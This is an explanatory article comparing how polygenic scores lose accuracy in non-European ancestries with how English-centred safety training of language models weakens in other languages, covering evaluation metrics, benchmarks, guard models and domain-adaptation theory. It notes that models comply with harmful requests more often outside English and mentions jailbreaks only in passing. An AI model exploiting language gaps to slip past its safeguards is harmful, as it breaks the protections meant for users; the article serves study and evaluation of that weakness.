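# Population-skewed training data: what polygenic scores show about how AI safety training generalizes across languages

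## Polygenic scores, safety training and the skew in their data

A polygenic score predicts a trait or disease risk from a person's DNA. Geneticists calculate it by adding up many DNA variants, each multiplied by an estimated weight. Most of the weights come from studies of people of European ancestry, and the scores are less accurate for people whose genomes differ from that group's.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a similar problem. Before releasing a model, developers train it, mostly in English, to refuse harmful requests. Many models refuse less often when the same request is in another language.

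Geneticists have been measuring the skew in their samples since at least 2009. To address it, they have tried recruiting more diverse cohorts, searching for the variants that cause a trait, and using data from large populations to improve predictions in small ones. Which of these remedies would also work for AI safety training depends on how similar the two problems are, and therefore on how people build polygenic scores and safety-trained models.

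### Building a polygenic score

At most positions in the genome, everyone carries the same DNA letter. A position where people differ is called a variant, and its versions are called alleles. People inherit one copy of each non-sex chromosome from each parent, so they carry zero, one or two copies of any given allele.

The weights come from a genome-wide association study, or GWAS. Researchers recruit a large group of people, measure a trait such as height, and read each person's DNA at many positions. Then they test each variant separately to see whether people with more copies of an allele (zero, one or two) tend to be taller. The slope of that relationship is the variant's estimated effect, such as half a centimetre per copy. With millions of tests, chance alone produces tens of thousands of apparent associations, so geneticists accept a single variant only if its p-value is below 5 ×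 10⁻⁸. A variant with no real association would meet this threshold about once in twenty million tests.

A score can also include variants that miss the significance cut-off, since many small effects are real even though no study is large enough to confirm them individually. Duncan, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of polygenic risk score usage and performance in diverse human populations*, built height scores once from only the variants that pass the cut-off and once with no cut-off.

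Before using the raw effects, analysts usually shrink the estimates to limit overfitting and drop variants that largely duplicate a neighbour or show too weak an association (Zeltser, Dang and colleagues, 2025, *ApplyPolygenicScore*). They also leave out most rare variants. A variant normally counts as common if its less frequent allele makes up at least 1% of the copies in a population, according to *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations*.

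What remains is a list of variants and weights. For person *i*, the score is

score*ᵢ* = β₁ × d*ᵢ*₁ + β₂ × d*ᵢ*₂ + … + β*ₘ* × d*ᵢₘ*

where each β is a variant's weight, each d is the number of copies of the relevant allele that the person carries, and *m* is the number of variants on the list. The formula assumes that each variant acts independently of the others and that the effects simply add up.

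A toy score for height with three variants takes a few seconds to work out by hand:

| Variant | Weight per copy | Copies, person A | Copies, person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 cm | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 cm | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | +0.2 cm | 0 | 2 |

Person A scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 + 0 = 0.7 cm. Person B scores 0 − 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.1 cm. The scores predict that A will be 0.6 cm taller than B, other things being equal. On its own, a score gives only a position relative to other people, not a height.

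Real scores are the same sum with more terms. One for body mass index, published in 2023, uses 1,127 variants, with weights estimated from more than 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank research cohort. Zeltser and colleagues applied it to 1,071 cancer patients. It predicted their body mass index, but with low accuracy, which they attributed to a larger role for non-genetic factors.

Accuracy here usually means R squared, the share of the variation in a trait that the score explains. Researchers measure it in a target sample, a group of people who were not in the original study's sample (the discovery sample). Overlap between the two samples, or close relatives in both, would bias the result. Suppose heights in the target sample have a variance of 50 square centimetres, and the errors left after subtracting each person's predicted height have a variance of 40. R squared is 1 − 40/50, or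 0.2. For a disease that people either have or lack, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead. This is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, and a value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

No polygenic score can reach an R squared of 1, because genes do not account for all the variation in a trait. The limit is lower still for the usual scores, which add up the effects of individual variants. *Principles and methods for transferring polygenic risk scores across global populations* (Kachuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) puts it at the share of variation that such a sum can capture using the variants on the genotyping chip and those that software can infer from them. That share can differ between populations, and within one population by age, sex and socioeconomic status, so a low R squared in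 a new group may have causes other than bad weights.

### Causal variants, markers and ancestry

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) finds genetic variants that are correlated with a trait. Many of these are marker variants, which don't affect the trait themselves but tend to be inherited together with a causal variant that does.

Suppose that each copy of the "tall" allele of variant C adds 1 cm of height in every human population. The study measured only M, a nearby variant on the same chromosome that has no effect on height. Of 100 chromosomes from the discovery population, 50 carry the letter G at M, and 45 of those also carry the tall allele at C. Only 5 of the other 50 carry the tall allele. A chromosome with G therefore carries 0.9 tall alleles on average and one without G carries 0.1, so the study gives M a weight of 0.8 cm per copy of G.

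In a sample of 100 chromosomes from a second population, 50 again carry G, but only 30 of those carry the tall allele, compared with 20 of the other 50. The true difference associated with G is therefore 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 cm, but the score still adds 0.8 cm. The populations differ in linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between nearby variants in a population, while the biology of C is the same in both.

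In a third population, only 2 chromosomes in 100 carry the tall allele. Even a score that used C itself, with the right weight, would explain very little there, because nearly everyone has zero copies. This is the effect of allele frequency, which is how common one version of a variant is in a population. A study can also easily miss an allele that is rare among its own participants. Navoly, in *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics*, gives the example of a damaging variant in the gene TNNT2 that raises the risk of heart failure. A study of more than 260,000 Japanese people found the variant, which a study of Europeans alone could not have detected.

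Kachuri and colleagues note that many of the variants in current scores are markers rather than causal variants, and that designers of the early genotyping chips chose variants common in Europeans. Researchers use a statistical method called fine-mapping to try to find which of several correlated variants is the causal one.

Linkage disequilibrium differs between populations because of their histories. Chromosomes swap pieces when the body makes eggs and sperm, and over many generations this separates variants that were once inherited together. Populations that left Africa went through a bottleneck, a sharp fall in numbers that reduced their genetic diversity and left them with long blocks of correlated variants. African populations kept more diversity and have shorter blocks. A marker that tracks a causal variant well in Europeans can therefore be too far from it to be much use in, for example,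 Yoruba people.

Ancestry in this literature means genetic similarity, which researchers should distinguish from race, a social classification. They usually measure it with principal component analysis, which reduces each genome to a few coordinates that place genetically similar people close together. Genetic distance is how far a person lies from the centre of the discovery sample on those coordinates. Labels such as "European" or "East Asian" come from drawing somewhat arbitrary boundaries on a continuum. Kachuri and colleagues show that when researchers sorted hospital patients in Los Angeles this way, 6% fitted no group and another 17% fell into an "admixed American" group, whose members have recent ancestors from several continents.

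A polygenic score's portability is how well it keeps its accuracy in people unlike its training group. Relative accuracy measures this as the accuracy in the new population divided by the accuracy in the training population. For example, a score with an R squared of 0.20 in the training population and 0.05 in a new one has a relative accuracy of 25%.

### How a language model learns to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining. They adjust the model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word fragment in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The text covers many languages, but very unevenly. Researchers call a language high-resource if much digital text is available for training and low-resource if little is, though each study sets its own cut-off. After pretraining, the model has learned a lot about the world and dozens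 of languages, and it will continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one.

Safety training comes afterwards and uses a far smaller and narrower set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, such as a refusal to help build a bomb or a helpful reply about storing fireworks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparisons without the second model. Constitutional AI replaces many of the human comparisons with a model's judgements based on a written list of principles. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful answers, and developers train the model on the failures.

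In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies selected from about 1,500 search results. They concluded that developers built most alignment methods with English in mind, and that these methods need large amounts of labelled data, which few other languages have. They list uneven pretraining coverage and a shortage of preference data from native speakers among the causes of weaker safety in those languages. The skew therefore affects both pretraining, when the model learns a language, and safety training, when it learns what to refuse in that language. The two effects are hard for outsiders to separate because a language with little web text usually has few safety examples as well.

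A developer who trains a model on English examples and releases it worldwide is relying on cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language appears in another. We would expect less transfer between languages that have little in common. Researchers call this difference linguistic distance, and some measure it by grammar, others by descent, sound or script.

Researchers test safety training by sending a model a set of harmful requests and measuring the share it answers instead of refusing, called the harmful compliance rate. Papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal, usually report the same kind of measure as an attack success rate. A model can score zero by refusing everything, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests it refuses, using requests that may look alarming ("how do I kill a Python process?").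 If a model answers 10 of 200 harmful requests in Swahili and refuses 30 of 200 harmless ones, its harmful compliance rate is 5% and its over-refusal rate is 15%. Most Swahili speakers would probably not consider a new version an improvement if it lowered the first rate to 2% but raised the second to 40%.

Researchers also have to decide which answers count as harmful, including muddled or irrelevant replies that neither refuse the request nor give a criminal much help. They often leave this decision to another language model, which can fail in the languages that matter here. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an issue brief on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) and cyber risks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives an example. Government institutes led by Singapore's translated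 more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. In several of these languages, the automated judges' ratings differed materially from those of human experts, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Telugu.

A chatbot may also be protected by a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. When a product gives a harmful answer in Telugu, either the model failed to refuse or the guard model failed to catch it. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear which failure explains weaker safety outside English, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

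### How skewed the data are

As of mid-2025, people of European ancestry made up 90.53% of all GWAS participants, according to Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues (2026) in *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS*. They also report that the share of studies conducted mainly on Europeans has dropped only 5% since the first such count in 2009.

Estimates of the European share of participants in genome-wide association studies (GWAS) are less precise than their two decimal places imply. The GWAS Diversity Monitor, a running tally by the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science at the University of Oxford, put the share at 89.31% in March 2020 and at 95.67% in a later, undated update. The Centre says the rise is likely due to a surge of papers that use UK Biobank. The tally counts people again for every study that includes them, so UK Biobank's roughly half a million mostly European volunteers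 are counted repeatedly. Navoly counts studies instead of participants and gives a European share of 86%.

The repeat counting also matters because each new study of the same volunteers yields weights for another trait, and those weights again come from Europeans. The GWAS Catalog team finds UK Biobank in around 30% of all entries in its public register of these studies. About 70% of those studies restrict their analysis to participants with the European label, so about a fifth of all catalogued studies use this one British cohort with its non-European members left out.

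The studies that use polygenic scores are also skewed by population. Duncan and colleagues reviewed 733 of them from 2008 to 2017, the first decade of the method. Of these, 67% used exclusively European samples and 19% used exclusively Asian samples, mostly from East Asian countries such as China and Japan. African, Latino or Hispanic, and Indigenous peoples together accounted for 3.8%. Relative to world population, Europeans had about 4.6 times their proportional share, while people of African ancestry had 17% of theirs and Middle Eastern populations 10%. Many more scores have become available since 2017. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) counts more than 4,735 in the public PGS Catalog and reports that newer entries draw more often on African, Asian and multi-ancestry data.

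For language models, the available counts are of papers, tests and company reports, which are only indirect evidence about the training data. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, and excluded the 28% that were unrelated to language model safety. Of the rest, 169 studied only English and 49 studied another language or several languages. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied.

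Yong and colleagues describe the gap as widening. English-only papers did increase their lead, from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but their share has hardly changed, from 73% in 2021 (8 of 11 papers) to 77% in 2024 (118 of 153). The researchers' search covered only one family of conferences, and only papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, so the totals are a sample.

A second count comes closer to actual training. Among the top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, 24 came with a system report. Twenty of the 24 supported a wide range of languages, and only 5 had reports describing safety training and red-teaming in more than one language. Developers may do work they don't report, and the count dates from May 2025, several generations of models ago.

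The more recent brief from the Frontier Model Forum, dated July 2026, gives little sign of change. It describes safety training outside English as rare and, where it happens, limited to a handful of high-resource languages. The Forum's members are well placed to know, but the brief gives no dataset sizes to support this. It does report that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, out of more than 7,000 that people speak. The benchmarks in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues fit that range, with 10 languages in XSafety, 12 in LinguaSafe, 14 in ML-Bench and 17 in PolygloToxicityPrompts. The review found only a few benchmarks for African languages, including one that tests refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala.

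Twenty languages out of 7,000 is under 0.3%, but coverage is better for most people than that share suggests. XSafety's ten languages include English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, which together have billions of speakers. Coverage is thin for speakers of other languages, and the Frontier Model Forum proposes addressing this with tiers. Developers would test priority languages in full, give a further group basic coverage, and ensure a minimum level of safety in low-resource languages. Governments and companies have also taken up the subject in the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, which recognise the need for stronger multilingual capabilities and for evaluations in under-represented languages.

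The table pairs terms from the two fields. Terms in the same row refer to things that have the same role in their systems, though the mechanisms behind them may differ.

| Polygenic scores | Safety training |
|---|---|
| Cohort: the people in the association study | Safety data: the requests, answers and comparisons used in training |
| Ancestry | Language |
| Genetic distance from the training group | Linguistic distance from the main training language |
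| Accuracy: R squared | Refusal: harmful compliance rate, read together with over-refusal |
| Portability | Cross-lingual transfer |

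## What theory predicts when the population changes

Geneticists can estimate part of a polygenic score's loss of accuracy in a new population before testing it there. They need that population's allele frequencies and linkage disequilibrium, which public reference panels of genomes supply. *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for this estimate. Machine learning has a theory of the same problem, but it is much less useful for predicting how often a chatbot will refuse harmful requests in Swahili.

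### The formula for relative accuracy

A score's accuracy depends partly on how many causal variants lie behind the trait, and nobody can estimate that number precisely. Wang and colleagues got around this by predicting relative accuracy instead. If two populations share the same causal variants, the unknown number cancels out of the ratio. With the training population as 1 and the new population as 2, the formula is

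R₂² / R₁² ≈ ρ² × (h₂² / h₁²) × T² × (V₁ / V₂)

Here ρ is the correlation between the causal variants' effects in the two populations, and h² is heritability, the share of a trait's variation that genetic differences account for. T compares how well the markers track the causal variants in the two populations. V is the variance of people's scores.

The effect correlation and the heritabilities scale the result. Suppose differences in markers and allele frequencies alone leave a score with 46% of its accuracy. If the effect correlation is 0.9, the formula multiplies 46% by 0.9 squared, or 0.81, which leaves about 37%. If heritability is also lower in the new population, at 0.4 instead of 0.5, about 30% remains.

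T takes more work:

T = Σₖ [√(qₖ₂ / qₖ₁) × Σⱼ rⱼₖ₁ rⱼₖ₂] ÷ Σₖ Σⱼ rⱼₖ₁²

The index k runs over the markers in the score and j over the causal variants. Each r is the correlation between a marker and a causal variant in one population, which is linkage disequilibrium. Each q is p(1 − p), where p is the marker's allele frequency, so q is largest when half of all chromosomes carry the allele.

With one marker, one causal variant and unchanged frequencies, T² reduces to r₂²/r₁². If the squared correlation is 0.8 in the training population and 0.6 in the new one, the marker explains 0.6/0.8 = 75% as much variation in the new population. For marker M in the earlier height example, the correlation with the causal variant drops from 0.8 to 0.2, so its relative accuracy is 0.2²/0.8² = 0.04/0.64, or about 6%.

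The formula multiplies the correlations from the two populations because analysts learn the weights in one population and apply them in the other. If a marker allele tends to accompany the tall allele in one population and the short allele in the other, the product is negative and the marker reduces T.

Allele frequencies affect relative accuracy through both q and V. If every marker became half as variable in the new population, the two effects would cancel and relative accuracy would stay the same. Relative accuracy falls when variability changes by different proportions at different markers. For example, if a score uses two causal variants that contribute equally in the original population, and in the new population one is a quarter as variable while the other is unchanged, then T² is ((0.5 + 1)/2)² = 0.56, V₁/V₂ is 1/0.625 = 1.6, and relative accuracy is 90%.

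This part of the formula assumes that each causal variant explains the same amount of variation however common it is, which means rarer variants have larger effects. When Wang and colleagues relaxed this assumption in simulations, the formula overestimated the loss, by up to 8.5 percentage points in people of African ancestry.

### Simulations with the same causes everywhere

To test the formula, Wang and colleagues took the real genomes of 351,983 UK Biobank participants and simulated traits for them. Each trait had 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 causal variants, with effects that correlated perfectly across ancestries. They ran the association study on 313,284 people of European ancestry and left the causal variants out of the data, so the score could include only markers.

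Relative accuracy averaged about 91% in people of South Asian ancestry, 77% in East Asian ancestry and 46% in African ancestry. A score can therefore lose more than half its accuracy even when the biology is the same in both populations.

The formula's predictions were within about 5% of the simulated values, even when the researchers pretended not to know the causal variants. In that case, they averaged over every variant that was within 100,000 DNA letters of a marker and had a squared correlation with it above 0.45. When they instead treated the markers themselves as causal, so that only allele frequencies could cause a loss, the prediction for African ancestry was too high by a factor of about two, because most of the loss there came from linkage disequilibrium.

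They also varied the size of the European study from 100,000 to 300,000 people. Larger studies raised accuracy by the same proportion in every ancestry, so relative accuracy didn't change. If a larger study doubled a score's R squared in Europeans from 0.10 to 0.20, then at a relative accuracy of 46%, it would rise from 0.046 to 0.092 in people of African ancestry. The absolute gap between the two groups would also double, from 0.054 to 0.108.

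For real traits, Wang and colleagues compared the loss of accuracy they measured with the loss that the formula predicts from differences in markers and frequencies. For example, if the formula predicts a relative accuracy of 40% and the measured value is 25%, those differences explain 60 of the 75 points lost, or 80%. For traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes, the researchers estimated that the differences explain 70 to 80% of the loss in people of African ancestry.

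Two later studies repeated the analysis. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) extended the formula to scores with about 2.9 million variants and to 54 traits, many of them behavioural. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (Saunders, Vrieze and Liu, 2026) applied it to smoking and drinking in All of Us, an American research cohort. The table shows the average share of the lost accuracy explained by differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency.

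| Study | Traits | African ancestry | East Asian ancestry | South Asian ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8 physical traits and diseases | 86% | 57% | 37% |
| Alemu and colleagues | Health, behaviour and education | 83% | 33% | 25% |
| Saunders and colleagues | Smoking and drinking | 84% | 67% | Not studied |

The formula agrees less well with the African-ancestry results than the share of the loss it explains suggests. For smoking and drinking, it predicted a relative accuracy of 19.3%, about five times the 3.8% that Saunders and colleagues measured. Because nearly all the accuracy was lost, the formula still accounts for 84% of the loss. The share can also exceed 100% when a score loses less accuracy than the formula predicts, as happened for LDL cholesterol in Alemu and colleagues' African-ancestry sample. A formula about averages is poorly suited to LDL cholesterol,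 because a single variant can strongly affect the score's accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that excluding one large-effect variant, which is much more common in people of African ancestry than in Europeans, lowered the score's relative accuracy in people of African ancestry from 40% to 16%.

Saunders and colleagues also tried a more direct check. In parts of the genome where chromosomes rarely swap pieces, correlations between variants are more alike across populations, so markers there should transfer better, and they did. But even in the quarter of variants with the least swapping, relative accuracy in people of African ancestry was only 2.7%, so differences in linkage disequilibrium can't be the whole explanation.

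For the Asian groups, the formula leaves more unexplained, and the estimates vary a lot between studies. The remainder could come from differences in genetic effects, heritability or environment. Separating these causes requires trait measurements from many people in the new population, and most non-European samples are too small. Wang and colleagues add that they may have understated the role of environment because all their participants lived in Britain.

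### A formula for one person

Relative accuracy describes a whole group, but people within a group differ in how far they are from the training sample. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, gave a formula for each individual. It compares how uncertain a person's genetic value is after training with how uncertain it was before:

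rᵢ² = 1 − (variance remaining after training) / (variance before training)

To calculate the two variances, they assume that every variant has a small effect drawn from the same normal distribution, with variance σᵦ². Before training, the genetic value of a person with standardised genotype xᵢ therefore has variance σᵦ²(xᵢ·xᵢ), where xᵢ·xᵢ is the sum of that person's squared genotype values.

Training reduces this uncertainty unevenly. Principal component analysis splits the variation among the training genomes into separate directions v₁, v₂ and so on, and λⱼ measures how much the genomes vary along direction j. Researchers learn most about the combined effects of variants along directions where their participants differ a lot. Bayes' rule gives the remaining variance, and dividing it by the starting variance gives

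rᵢ² = 1 − c × Σⱼ [(xᵢ·vⱼ)² / (c + λⱼ)] ÷ (xᵢ·xᵢ)

where xᵢ·vⱼ is the person's position along direction j, and c is the variance of non-genetic noise divided by σᵦ². In a sample as large as UK Biobank, λⱼ is much bigger than c for the main directions, so Ding and colleagues drop c from the denominator. The sum is then a squared distance from the centre of the training data, with each direction scaled by the training sample's own spread. In practice, its ratio to xᵢ·xᵢ correlates almost perfectly with ordinary genetic distance.

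Suppose c = 100 and two people each differ from the training average along a single direction. For the first person, λ is 900, so accuracy is 1 − 100/1,000 = 0.9. The training sample hardly varies along the second person's direction, so λ is 25 and accuracy is 1 − 100/125 = 0.2.

λ grows in proportion to the sample size. Four times as many participants of the same kind would raise the two accuracies to about 0.97 and 0.5, which narrows the gap. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, more European data left the ratio unchanged. The two results differ because Ding and colleagues' derivation treats the measured variants as the causal ones, so enough data will eventually pin down their effects. Wang and colleagues' scores contained only markers, and no amount of European data changes how well a marker tracks its causal variant in Yoruba people. Whether more of the same data helps therefore depends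 on whether the model has access to the causes.

Ding and colleagues also assume that each variant has the same effect in everyone. They describe their result as an upper bound on accuracy because effects may differ and the measured variants may miss part of a trait's heritability. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* shows that average effects can match while the effects of individual variants change with a person's ancestry, so evidence of similar average effects doesn't establish that each variant has the same effect in everyone.

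The formula also gives a calculated accuracy, which researchers still have to check against people's actual traits. Ding and colleagues found that accuracy fell with genetic distance in two biobanks. However, *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* reports that genetic distance only weakly predicts accuracy for individuals, and that socioeconomic measures predict it about as well.

### The nearest theory for machine learning

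Domain adaptation is the study of models trained on one kind of data (the source) and used on another (the target). Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on some people's email and then used on a new user's. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their main result is

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error

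Source error is how often the trained classifier is wrong on the source data. The best joint error is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of the same type could achieve. Divergence measures how different the source and target inputs are for classifiers of that type. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those fractions over all pairs of classifiers, so it runs from 0 to 2.

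The proof compares the trained classifier, A, with the best joint classifier, B. On the target data, A's error rate is at most B's error rate plus the rate at which A and B disagree. That disagreement rate exceeds the one on the source data by at most half the divergence. On the source data, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of A's and B's error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. With a source error of 2%, a divergence of 0.3 and a best joint error of 3%, the target error is at most 20%.

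The terms have rough counterparts in genetics and in safety training:

| Domain adaptation | Polygenic scores | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | Error in the training population | Wrong refusals and wrong answers in English |
| Divergence | Differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency | Differences between requests in English and in the new language |
| Best joint error | Differences in causal effects | Requests that no single model of this type handles correctly in both languages |

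Both theories include some quantities that researchers can estimate without labels and others that they can't. They can estimate divergence from unlabelled inputs, and linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies from genotypes alone. Estimating the best joint error requires correct labels from the target, and estimating ρ and h₂² requires trait measurements from the new population.

The match is less close when the causal variants are missing from the data. If a model has only markers, the relationship between its inputs and the trait changes with the population, and the theory counts that change as part of the best joint error. The equivalent in safety training would be a model that learned to refuse certain English phrasings instead of harmful requests as such.

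The bound gives no usable number for refusal. It is an upper limit on the error, whereas Wang and colleagues' formula is an estimate, and the limit is far too high for flexible models. A large neural network could represent two classifiers that agree on every English request and disagree on every Swahili one. The divergence is then 2, and the bound permits an error of 100%. Divergence might be much smaller if researchers measured it on the model's internal representations, which could be similar for the same request in two languages. But the bound also includes the best joint error, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes as impossible to estimate in this setting.

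In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) tested existing bounds of this kind on image classification. All were vacuous, meaning too loose to rule anything out, although combining them with a newer technique tightened them considerably.

Even a tight bound would limit only total error, which combines harmful compliance with over-refusal. If 1% of requests are harmful, a model that answers every request, including the harmful ones, has a total error of only 1%.

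The theory is more useful for thinking about what to add to the training data. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training that gives weight α to errors on a small set of target examples and 1 − α to errors on the large source set. The penalty for the difference between domains, which is half the divergence plus the best joint error, is then multiplied by 1 − α, so it halves at α = 0.5. But a small target set gives noisy estimates, so putting all the weight on it can be worse than using both sets. The best weight depends on the divergence and on the amount of data from each domain.

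### Equally good at home, different elsewhere

In practice, the same training method and data can produce many models that do equally well on the training population, rather than the single model with a single loss of accuracy assumed so far. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and one of their examples is a polygenic score.

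Which variant a polygenic score keeps from each cluster of correlated neighbours barely affects its accuracy in the population it was trained on. D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank data to build 1,000 scores that predict intraocular pressure, the pressure inside the eye, choosing different variants from the clusters for each score. They trained the scores on mostly British participants and tested them on other British participants and on a "non-British" group.

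The 1,000 scores performed about equally well on the British test data but varied far more on the non-British data. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so the scores that did best on the British data were hardly more likely than the others to do best on the non-British data. One score used the variants that PLINK, a popular genetics program, selects by default. It did slightly better than most on the British data and no better than the rest on the non-British data.

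Wang and colleagues' formula shows how this can happen. Two markers may each have a squared correlation of 0.8 with a causal variant in the training population. If one drops to 0.6 in the new population and the other to 0.2, their relative accuracies are 75% and 25%. An analyst with only the training population's data could not tell which marker to choose.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong features and every model trained on them has the same defect. With underspecification, a good model may be among the candidates, but the developer can't identify it from the usual tests. The researchers also found underspecification in neural networks for images, language and medical records, where changing only the random seed (the arbitrary starting point for training) produced models that behaved differently on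 new kinds of data.

D'Amour and colleagues didn't test refusals. If safety training is underspecified in the way they describe, two versions of a chatbot with identical harmful compliance rates in English could have very different rates in Swahili, and a developer would have to test in Swahili to see the difference. Choosing the version that is safer in Swahili might not reduce performance in English, since their results suggest that requiring good behaviour under new conditions need not reduce performance under the training conditions.

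## Measured accuracy of polygenic scores across ancestries

Scores trained on Europeans lose accuracy in other groups, and the loss is largest in people of African ancestry, as the theory predicts. Martin, Kanai and colleagues published one of the best-known measurements in *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities* (2019). They used European data to build scores for 17 traits, all body measurements or blood tests, and tested them on UK Biobank participants of different ancestries. Wang and colleagues summarise the average losses, relative to people of European ancestry, as about 37% in people of South Asian ancestry, 50% in East Asian and 78% in African. At those rates, a score with an R squared of 0.20 in Europeans would have an R squared of about 0.13, 0.10 and 0.04 in those groups.

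These figures are approximate. In their accepted manuscript, Martin and colleagues gave losses closer to 60% for East Asian and 80% for African ancestry. Duncan and colleagues, in an earlier comparison that Wang and colleagues also cite, found a loss of about 64% for African ancestry. In all of these estimates, the loss for African ancestry is more than half.

Martin and colleagues also checked whether Europeans are simply easier to predict. They ran association studies of equal size in UK Biobank and in BioBank Japan, a cohort of Japanese hospital patients, for the same 17 traits and five diseases. For both British and Japanese people, scores trained on data from their own country were more accurate. Both sets of scores did poorly in British people of African descent. The cohorts also differ in health, since UK Biobank recruited unusually healthy volunteers, but the pattern suggests that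 accuracy depends on similarity to the training sample. When Ding and colleagues ran simulations with a training sample of 5,000 people from Nigerian and Caribbean groups, accuracy again fell with distance from the training sample.

Polygenic scores for behavioural traits seem to lose more accuracy across ancestries than scores for physical traits. Saunders and colleagues tested scores for five smoking and drinking traits on 217,812 participants in All of Us, using weights from studies of up to 2.7 million people of European ancestry. The table gives the average relative accuracy in each group.

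| Study | Traits | South Asian | Hispanic or admixed American | East Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues | Body measurements and blood tests | 63% | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| Alemu and colleagues | Health, behaviour and social outcomes | 51% | Not reported | 37% | 24% |
| Saunders and colleagues | Smoking and drinking | Not studied | 36% | 22.5% | 3.8% |

Saunders and colleagues suggest that culture and environment make substance use harder to predict across populations. Alemu and colleagues found that scores for traits closer to biology kept more of their accuracy than scores for social and behavioural traits. But some of the ratios in the last row compare very small numbers. Depending on the trait, the smoking and drinking scores explained 0.32% to 11% of the variation in Europeans and 0.01% to 0.47% in people of African ancestry.

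The East Asian figure in that row also covers only two of the five traits, because too few East Asian participants had data on the others. One is drinks per week, which depends heavily on a variant in the gene *ALDH2* that affects how the body breaks down alcohol. The variant is common in East Asia and extremely rare elsewhere, so European studies can hardly measure its effect.

### Accuracy along a continuous distance

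A group's average accuracy doesn't show how accuracy varies among its members, so Ding and colleagues estimated accuracy for each person. They trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 UK Biobank participants labelled white British, then applied the scores to 36,778 people in ATLAS, a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles. They calculated each person's genetic distance using 20 principal components, and each person's expected accuracy using their formula for individual-level accuracy.

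The correlation between distance and accuracy averaged −0.95 across the 84 traits, where −1 would mean accuracy falling in a perfectly straight line. It was also negative within each ancestry group, ranging from −0.43 among East Asian Americans to −0.85 among African Americans. Even among people of European ancestry, scores were 14% less accurate for the tenth furthest from the training sample than for the nearest tenth.

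Accuracy also overlapped between groups. For height, the nearest tenth of Hispanic and Latino patients had the same average accuracy, 0.71, as the furthest tenth of European-ancestry patients. A clinic that used group averages to decide who should receive a score would treat these two sets of patients differently, even though their average accuracy is the same. The individual method also covers the 6% of patients who fitted no group, whose accuracies for height ranged from 0.21 to 0.63.

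The −0.95 correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Ding and colleagues calculated the accuracies with a formula that depends on distance, which nearly guarantees a tight relationship. Their accuracy also refers to a person's genetic value, the part of the trait that the measured variants account for, so an accuracy of 0.71 for height doesn't mean that the score explains 71% of the variation in people's actual heights.

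The better evidence comes from measured traits. Ding and colleagues sorted the ATLAS patients into 20 bands by distance and compared scores with measured heights inside each band. The match weakened steadily as distance increased (correlation −0.92). Saunders and colleagues did the same for five traits in All of Us, using 20 equal bands of more than 10,000 people each. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96 for whether someone had ever smoked regularly, and between −0.77 and −0.94 for the other four traits.

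In All of Us, accuracy also declined with genetic distance within the European-ancestry group. The smoking score explained 12.7% of the variation in the nearest tenth and 8.7% in the furthest, a drop of nearly a third. That is about twice the average drop of 14% that Ding and colleagues calculated across their traits. The pattern was weaker for scores built from African-ancestry data, with a correlation of −0.33. The African-ancestry study was about 22 times smaller than the European one, so its scores may have been too noisy to show a clear trend.

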